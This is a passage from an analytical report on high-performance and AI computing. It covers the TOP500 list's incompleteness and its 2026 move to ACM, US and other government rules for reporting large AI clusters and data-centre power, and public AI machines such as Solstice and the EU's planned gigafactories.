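Whoever paid, the people behind LineShine wanted recognition. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the machine's submission to the list was more surprising than its speed. Goodrich thought China hoped to persuade the world that export controls were useless. Three days after the win, Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong-developed LineShine tops latest TOP500 supercomputer ranking* (2026) publicised it with a picture of the chief designer, Lu Yutong, receiving the award. Lu told the conference that LineShine was open to international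 collaboration, and Lockwood met a researcher from outside China who was already using it.

CTyun HPC, the China Telecom machine that joined the list in November 2026, also uses Chinese chips (Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators). Two machines are a small sample, but they fit the idea that Chinese owners will submit their systems once American suppliers can no longer punish them for it.

The Chinese case is therefore strong evidence that secrecy keeps systems off the list, but the secrecy was meant to keep information from a foreign government, not from competitors. American AI companies have no comparable reason to hide from export controls. China's return to the list in 2026 is evidence that recognition matters. LineShine's designers used four and a half hours of machine time, by Lockwood's count, on the winning run because they valued first place. At the listed power, the run used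 about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost roughly $19,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### What the list's authors concede

Strohmaier acknowledged in November 2025 that growth on the list had "tremendously slowed down", but said "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that". According to Lockwood's account of the presentation, China had stopped submitting systems, AI companies and hyperscalers had never really started, and owners were retiring machines long before newer ones pushed them off the list. Lockwood took this as a tacit admission that the list had a poor future unless it changed.

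The clusters missing from the list could account for much of its slowdown. The Next Platform extended the list's historical trend to late 2025. By its estimate, the largest machine should have had a 64-bit peak of about 8 exaflop/s, and the list's total peak should have been perhaps twice the actual 22.2 exaflop/s. Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs, had a 64-bit peak of about 13.4 exaflop/s, and the 98,304 H100s in Meta's large training test had another 6.6. Adding those two clusters would have put the largest machine above the trend and made up about nine-tenths of the shortfall in the list's total.

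The industry therefore may not have fallen behind its historical pace in 64-bit computing, even if government laboratories did. The calculation uses theoretical peak performance, and the historical trend comes from a list that was also incomplete, so it shows only that the missing clusters are large enough to affect the comparison.

Strohmaier also conceded that the list was behind on new hardware. Nvidia had been shipping its Blackwell GPUs in volume for most of a year, but they were only starting to appear on the list. Strohmaier suggested that scientific users were uneasy about them. Lockwood thinks those users couldn't get any, because Nvidia was filling the hyperscalers' orders first. The Blackwell machines Lockwood found on the list used servers with eight GPUs, while hyperscalers were filling data centres with 72-GPU racks. SoftBank got about 4,000 B200s, so a buyer outside the largest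 American companies could obtain some, but that doesn't show how long a laboratory would have had to wait.

### The handover in 2026

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, took over the TOP500 in June 2026, according to ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026). Hans Meuer's sons had managed the project since his death in 2014. One of them, Martin Meuer, said the family wanted an owner that would put the community's interests first and not try to make money from the list.

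The new steering committee includes the list's existing authors, Dongarra, Strohmaier and Horst Simon, and Christine Harvey, who chairs SIGHPC, ACM's special interest group on high-performance computing. The other members are Satoshi Matsuoka, Wu Feng and Anders Jensen. A separate technical committee took over producing the list, starting with the November 2026 edition. Lockwood noticed that nobody represents China, even though a Chinese machine had just taken first place.

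In 2025, Lockwood hoped that new governance would bring new ideas, since the list's three authors hadn't had the time or energy to deal with the ambiguities in the rules. The ISC announcement doesn't mention new rules or an AI ranking. The first edition under the technical committee still ranked machines by HPL, and the top ten stayed the same.

Two reforms have been under discussion. The committee could accept the Ozaki scheme, as long as programs still passed HPL's accuracy check, or it could specify the number formats for HPL-MxP. Accepting the scheme would raise some AI clusters' scores, and specifying the formats would make an HPL-MxP rank easier to interpret. But if companies such as xAI and Google stay off the list mainly because a rank brings them little, either change would attract few of them unless customers or regulators also started asking for the result.

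### The case for the list

The TOP500 began as a single exercise for a small conference in Mannheim. According to TOP500, its founders compiled a second edition for an American conference later in 1993 and found that comparing the two was more useful than either list alone. The project now has 68 editions based on the same benchmark, HPL, and that continuity is an argument against changing the benchmark's rules. If the committee accepted the Ozaki scheme, a B200 cluster's score could jump without any change to its hardware, and new results would no longer be comparable with three decades of old ones. A separate ranking would avoid this problem.

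Apart from the rankings, the TOP500 helps analysts follow what laboratories and companies are buying, because each entry records the machine's maker, processor, network and, in many cases, power consumption. For this purpose, The Next Platform studies only the new machines in each edition. The November 2025 list had 45, including 21 that combined Intel processors with Nvidia GPUs. The Next Platform calls the TOP500 an important dataset but warns that it doesn't cover the whole market.

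The organisers have also responded to complaints about HPL by publishing other benchmarks. In June 2026, Fugaku was ninth on HPL but third on HPCG, which tests memory speed. In HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that runs Fugaku, said the centre planned to keep the machine for ten years, partly because it would stay efficient at moving data. Matsuoka's place on the steering committee may bring more attention to how well machines move data.

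Lin argued in June that China's return had restored the TOP500's credibility. Lockwood agreed, provided people treat it as a ranking of machines for modelling and simulation, since the giant AI clusters are still missing. That seems the best way to read the list, though it isn't complete even for scientific machines. NCSA is still absent from it, and OceanLight and Tianhe-3 have never appeared.

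## What governments know about private clusters, and what they are building themselves

For about fifteen months, the United States required owners to report their largest AI clusters. The government kept the reports confidential, and President Trump ended the requirement in January 2025, just as private clusters were becoming large enough for it to apply. Most reporting requirements proposed since then have concerned electricity use. Today's public AI machines are far smaller than the leading private clusters, and the larger ones that governments have announced depend on money from companies.

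### The threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text, in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023), applied to any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The owner had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

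- All the machines were in a single data centre.
- Every machine could reach every other over links faster than 100 gigabits per second.
- The cluster's theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

A rate of 10²⁰ is 100 exaflop/s. The order didn't specify a number format, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out, so the number of chips depends on which one an owner chose:

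10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

An owner who used Nvidia's 8-bit rate with sparsity would have reached the threshold with about 25,000 chips. The words "theoretical maximum" and "integer" support the 8-bit reading, since a chip's rate is highest in its shortest number format.

The table compares known clusters with the threshold of 100 exaflop/s.

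| Cluster | Date | 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | 8-bit peak, exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Eagle | November 2023 | 14 | 29 |
| Each of Meta's H100 clusters | March 2024 | 24 | 49 |
| Colossus, first 100,000 GPUs | September 2024 | 99 | 198 |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 44 | 88 |
| Colossus, enlarged | February 2025 | 198 | 396 |

When Biden signed the order, no publicly known cluster was close to the threshold. In September 2024, Colossus was 1% below it at 16-bit precision and at nearly double the threshold at 8-bit. Google's Papillion site would also have exceeded it at 8-bit in August 2024, if its buildings counted as one data centre. The order had been revoked by the time Colossus was clearly over the threshold at both precisions.

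### What owners reported

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful AI models. According to a White House fact sheet from the same month, archived by the American Presidency Project, these companies also had to report any large clusters able to train such models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major developers and computing providers had responded.

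BIS collected the answers under the Defense Production Act, which forbids the government to publish them unless the President decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence. The survey therefore added almost nothing to the public record. In September 2024 BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters (Federal Register, 2024). With full answers to its survey, BIS could presumably have given a narrower range, though it may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing anything about a particular company.

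The estimate appeared in a proposed rule that would have made reporting permanent. Owners would have emailed BIS every quarter about any cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, then answered the agency's questions within 30 days. The proposal raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and excluded sparsity from the count, but it still didn't specify a number format.

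It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, so it would have covered clusters spread over several buildings, like the one Meta used for its 98,304-GPU test. It might also have treated Microsoft's linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as one cluster, depending on whether BIS considered the link between them "data center networking".

The topics BIS had to ask about all concerned models, including how a company trained them, who held them and how they performed in safety tests. BIS could have added questions about chips or power, but the proposal didn't list any.

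The rule seems to have gone no further. In November 2024, the policy tracker AGORA still listed it as a proposal in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, Trump revoked Biden's order and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions under it that conflicted with the new policy.

Even a final rule would have relied on companies' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the United States, the EU and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures that developers report. Checking a cluster is easier than checking a training run, because satellite images and permits give outsiders a rough idea of a site's size.

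### The argument over mandatory reporting

Pilz and colleagues argue that governments know less about AI development as the public sector's share of computing falls. They suggest that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest clusters and the total extent of their infrastructure. Officials could then compare their country with others and plan with better information.

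Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a fuller case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They consider public information too coarse for a government that needs to know who can train the most capable models. Figures on computing power would help officials forecast which developers will matter and what their models may be able to do. Heim also worked on the study by Pilz and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent.

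Sastry and colleagues also recall the Cold War "missile gap", when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles put pressure on the United States to build more of its own. They think better information about computing could prevent a similar mistake, although in some cases it could intensify a race.

They acknowledge that a list of clusters and their owners would not show how the chips are used, because most AI developers rent them. They therefore want cloud companies to report very large customers too. For example, such a list would show SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 but would not show its tenant, Anthropic.

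Companies objected mainly to the details of the BIS proposal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that no leading developer had opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for two reports a year instead of four, and OpenAI wanted standardised questions limited to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected in principle, arguing that the government shouldn't use an emergency law for routine data collection. Bullock thought the proposal was legal, though earlier surveys under that law had mostly been one-off studies of an industry.

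The least convincing objection is that reporting would burden companies. BIS expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is about two months' work for one person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked its members and concluded that this was too low, because reports would need input from engineers, lawyers and sales forecasters. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, agreed and also wanted more time to answer questions. But even if the true figure were ten times higher and each hour cost $200, a company would spend about $670,000 a year, or 0.01% of what the hardware in Colossus cost. Reporting only a cluster's location and chips would take much less time than answering the questions about models.

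Security is a more serious concern. BIS had proposed collecting reports by email, and CCIA asked for a safer method. Both trade groups wanted the reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Sastry and colleagues favour reporting but warn that a central collection would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies, and that officials could take what they learned to a competitor.

How strong the secrecy objection is depends on what owners have to report. Rivals can already estimate the power of most large sites from images, and xAI announced its own GPU counts. Plans for the next six months are more sensitive, because they could reveal a purchase or a site before the company has secured it. An annual report on clusters already running would avoid much of this risk but give officials less warning of new ones.

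Securities law has so far produced better public evidence about private clusters than the executive order did. SpaceX disclosed details of Colossus 2 because it was preparing to sell shares, but a company that stays private doesn't have to disclose such details.

### Proposals to measure electricity

By December 2026, American officials and legislators were proposing to collect data on power instead. The table covers three federal proposals, none of which was in force.

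| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Information Administration survey | Data centres of 1 megawatt or more | Energy use, every year |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Existing and proposed data centres | Owner, energy and water use, costs passed on to utility customers |
| Bill by Representatives Barragán and Beyer | AI data centres above 50 megawatts | Environmental footprint, every year |

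The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, proposed its data center energy survey on 27 November and is taking comments until 26 January 2027. It expects about 1,400 respondents, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). By comparison, Epoch AI's dataset covers 99 sites.

The Data Center Oversight Act would do the most to inform the public, because the EIA would have to publish the data it collected. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced it in late October. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that owners could be fined up to $1 million a day for missing or misleading reports. Owners would also have to disclose any confidentiality agreements with public officials.

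The third bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), would require reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. Its 50-megawatt threshold is close to the one in Biden's order, which was 50,500 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. A 50-megawatt site with the same chips as Colossus 2 would hold roughly 40,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents, depending on whether the 50 megawatts included cooling.

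Some rules of this kind already exist. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers seeking a new grid connection of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and any duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power. Operators report their installed power and energy use to a European database, but the public sees only totals for groups of data centres. Few of the largest clusters are in the EU. Pilz and colleagues counted 50,000 H100-equivalents there in March 2025, against 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China.

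Electricity figures may be easier to obtain than chip counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes that countries monitor each other's AI chips, argues that electricity data is easier to share because it is less sensitive than other intelligence. But electricity data would not show which chips a site contains, and uncertainty about the chips can cause more error in estimates of the site's computing capacity than uncertainty about its power. Requiring owners to name their chips would therefore improve the estimates more than electricity data would.

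### Lux, Equinox and Solstice

Governments are also trying to get large AI machines of their own. In October 2025, two US national laboratories announced three.

| Machine | Host | GPUs | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | Fewer than about 9,000 (estimated) | Fewer than about 22,000 | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | Similar to Lux | Similar to Lux | Announced |
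| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 | About 250,000 if they are B200s | Announced |

Lux is the only one with a public benchmark result, and it entered the TOP500 at No. 14 in November 2026. Roach describes it as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. The other is presumably Discovery, Oak Ridge's next main supercomputer, which the laboratory announced at the same time. Lux gives Oak Ridge earlier access to AMD's newer MI355X GPUs.

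The estimate of Lux's size comes from its rank. HANGANG, two places higher, scored 342.6 petaflop/s, so Lux scored no more than that. AMD lists the MI355X's 64-bit peak as about 79 teraflop/s. If Lux reached at least half of its peak, it used fewer than about 9,000 GPUs. Even 9,000 would have only 1.5% of Colossus 2's 8-bit capacity.

Solstice would be a much bigger step. With B200s, it would have nearly six times El Capitan's 8-bit rate, enough to have made it the largest known AI site in the world in spring 2025. But Colossus 2 already has nearly six times Solstice's rate. If the private record keeps doubling every seven months, companies would have a 33-fold lead over Solstice in about a year and a half, the same lead Colossus 2 now has over El Capitan.

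Solstice could still do very well on the TOP500 with B200 GPUs. If each one performed as well as those in SoftBank's CHIE-4, Solstice would score about 3.3 exaflop/s, about 50% more than LineShine. With B300s, which have almost no 64-bit capacity, its GPUs would not get it close to the top ten.

### Who would pay for Solstice, and who could use it

Solstice's cost helps explain why the government wants partners. Its hardware would cost $3.5 billion, about six times as much as El Capitan, if each GPU cost roughly $35,000, as Pilz and colleagues' estimate implies for Colossus. Lockwood gives $100 million a year as a rough budget for one of the department's leading machines, so paying for Solstice at that rate would take 35 years.

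Argonne arranged Equinox and Solstice with Oracle and Nvidia, outside the department's usual purchasing process. Argonne's next conventional machine, Helios, is a separate project due in 2028. The Solstice announcement promised "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". At a supercomputing conference the following month, Lockwood asked colleagues from laboratories and cloud companies what this meant, and found that none of them really knew.

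Lockwood's own guess is that a cloud company might build a commercial data centre on land leased from the department and give the laboratory part of its computing in return. The laboratory would help pay for power, space and cooling, and would use a machine it didn't own. Lockwood, who had tried to arrange such partnerships while at Microsoft, calls this speculation. The guess is based on the department's plans to lease land. The department had identified 110 acres at Argonne that could support up to a gigawatt, and 100 acres at Oak Ridge that could support 800 megawatts.

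The power figures make it plausible. A hundred thousand B200s need about 210 megawatts of IT power, or 250 to 290 with cooling. If Solstice went on the Argonne land, more than 700 megawatts would be left for other uses. Federal policy also supports private building on public land. A July 2025 order told the Departments of the Interior, Energy and Defense to make land available for qualifying data centre projects, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

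If Lockwood is right, Solstice would be at least partly a private cluster on public land, and counting all of it as government capacity would overstate what the government controls. The same question of control may apply to Lux on a smaller scale, since Oak Ridge announced that it would "leverage" Oracle's cloud.

Scientists might care more about getting time on a cluster than about who owns it. Academic institutions produced about 65% of large machine-learning models in 2012 and 10% in 2023, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Researchers can rent GPUs, but renting 5,000 H100s at $3 an hour each costs $2.5 million a week. Even a tenth of Solstice would be valuable to them if the laboratory could allocate it by scientific merit, as it does with its own machines.

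### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU wants several machines of about the same size. At the same conference, Evangelos Floros, head of infrastructure at the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, described "AI Gigafactories" with 100,000 advanced AI processors each. He also said public-private partnerships were needed, but did not define how they would work. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

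That works out to about €43,000 per processor, which is more than Colossus's hardware cost per GPU, but the money may also have to cover buildings and power connections. One gigafactory with chips as fast as B200s would have five times the combined capacity of all the EU clusters that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025. All seven gigafactories together would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, only 20% more than Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

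The gigafactories could therefore add a lot of computing capacity in Europe, even if each site remained far behind the largest private clusters. How much of that capacity would be public depends on the partnerships. Companies that put up much of the €30 billion will presumably expect to use or sell much of the computing, leaving public researchers only a share.
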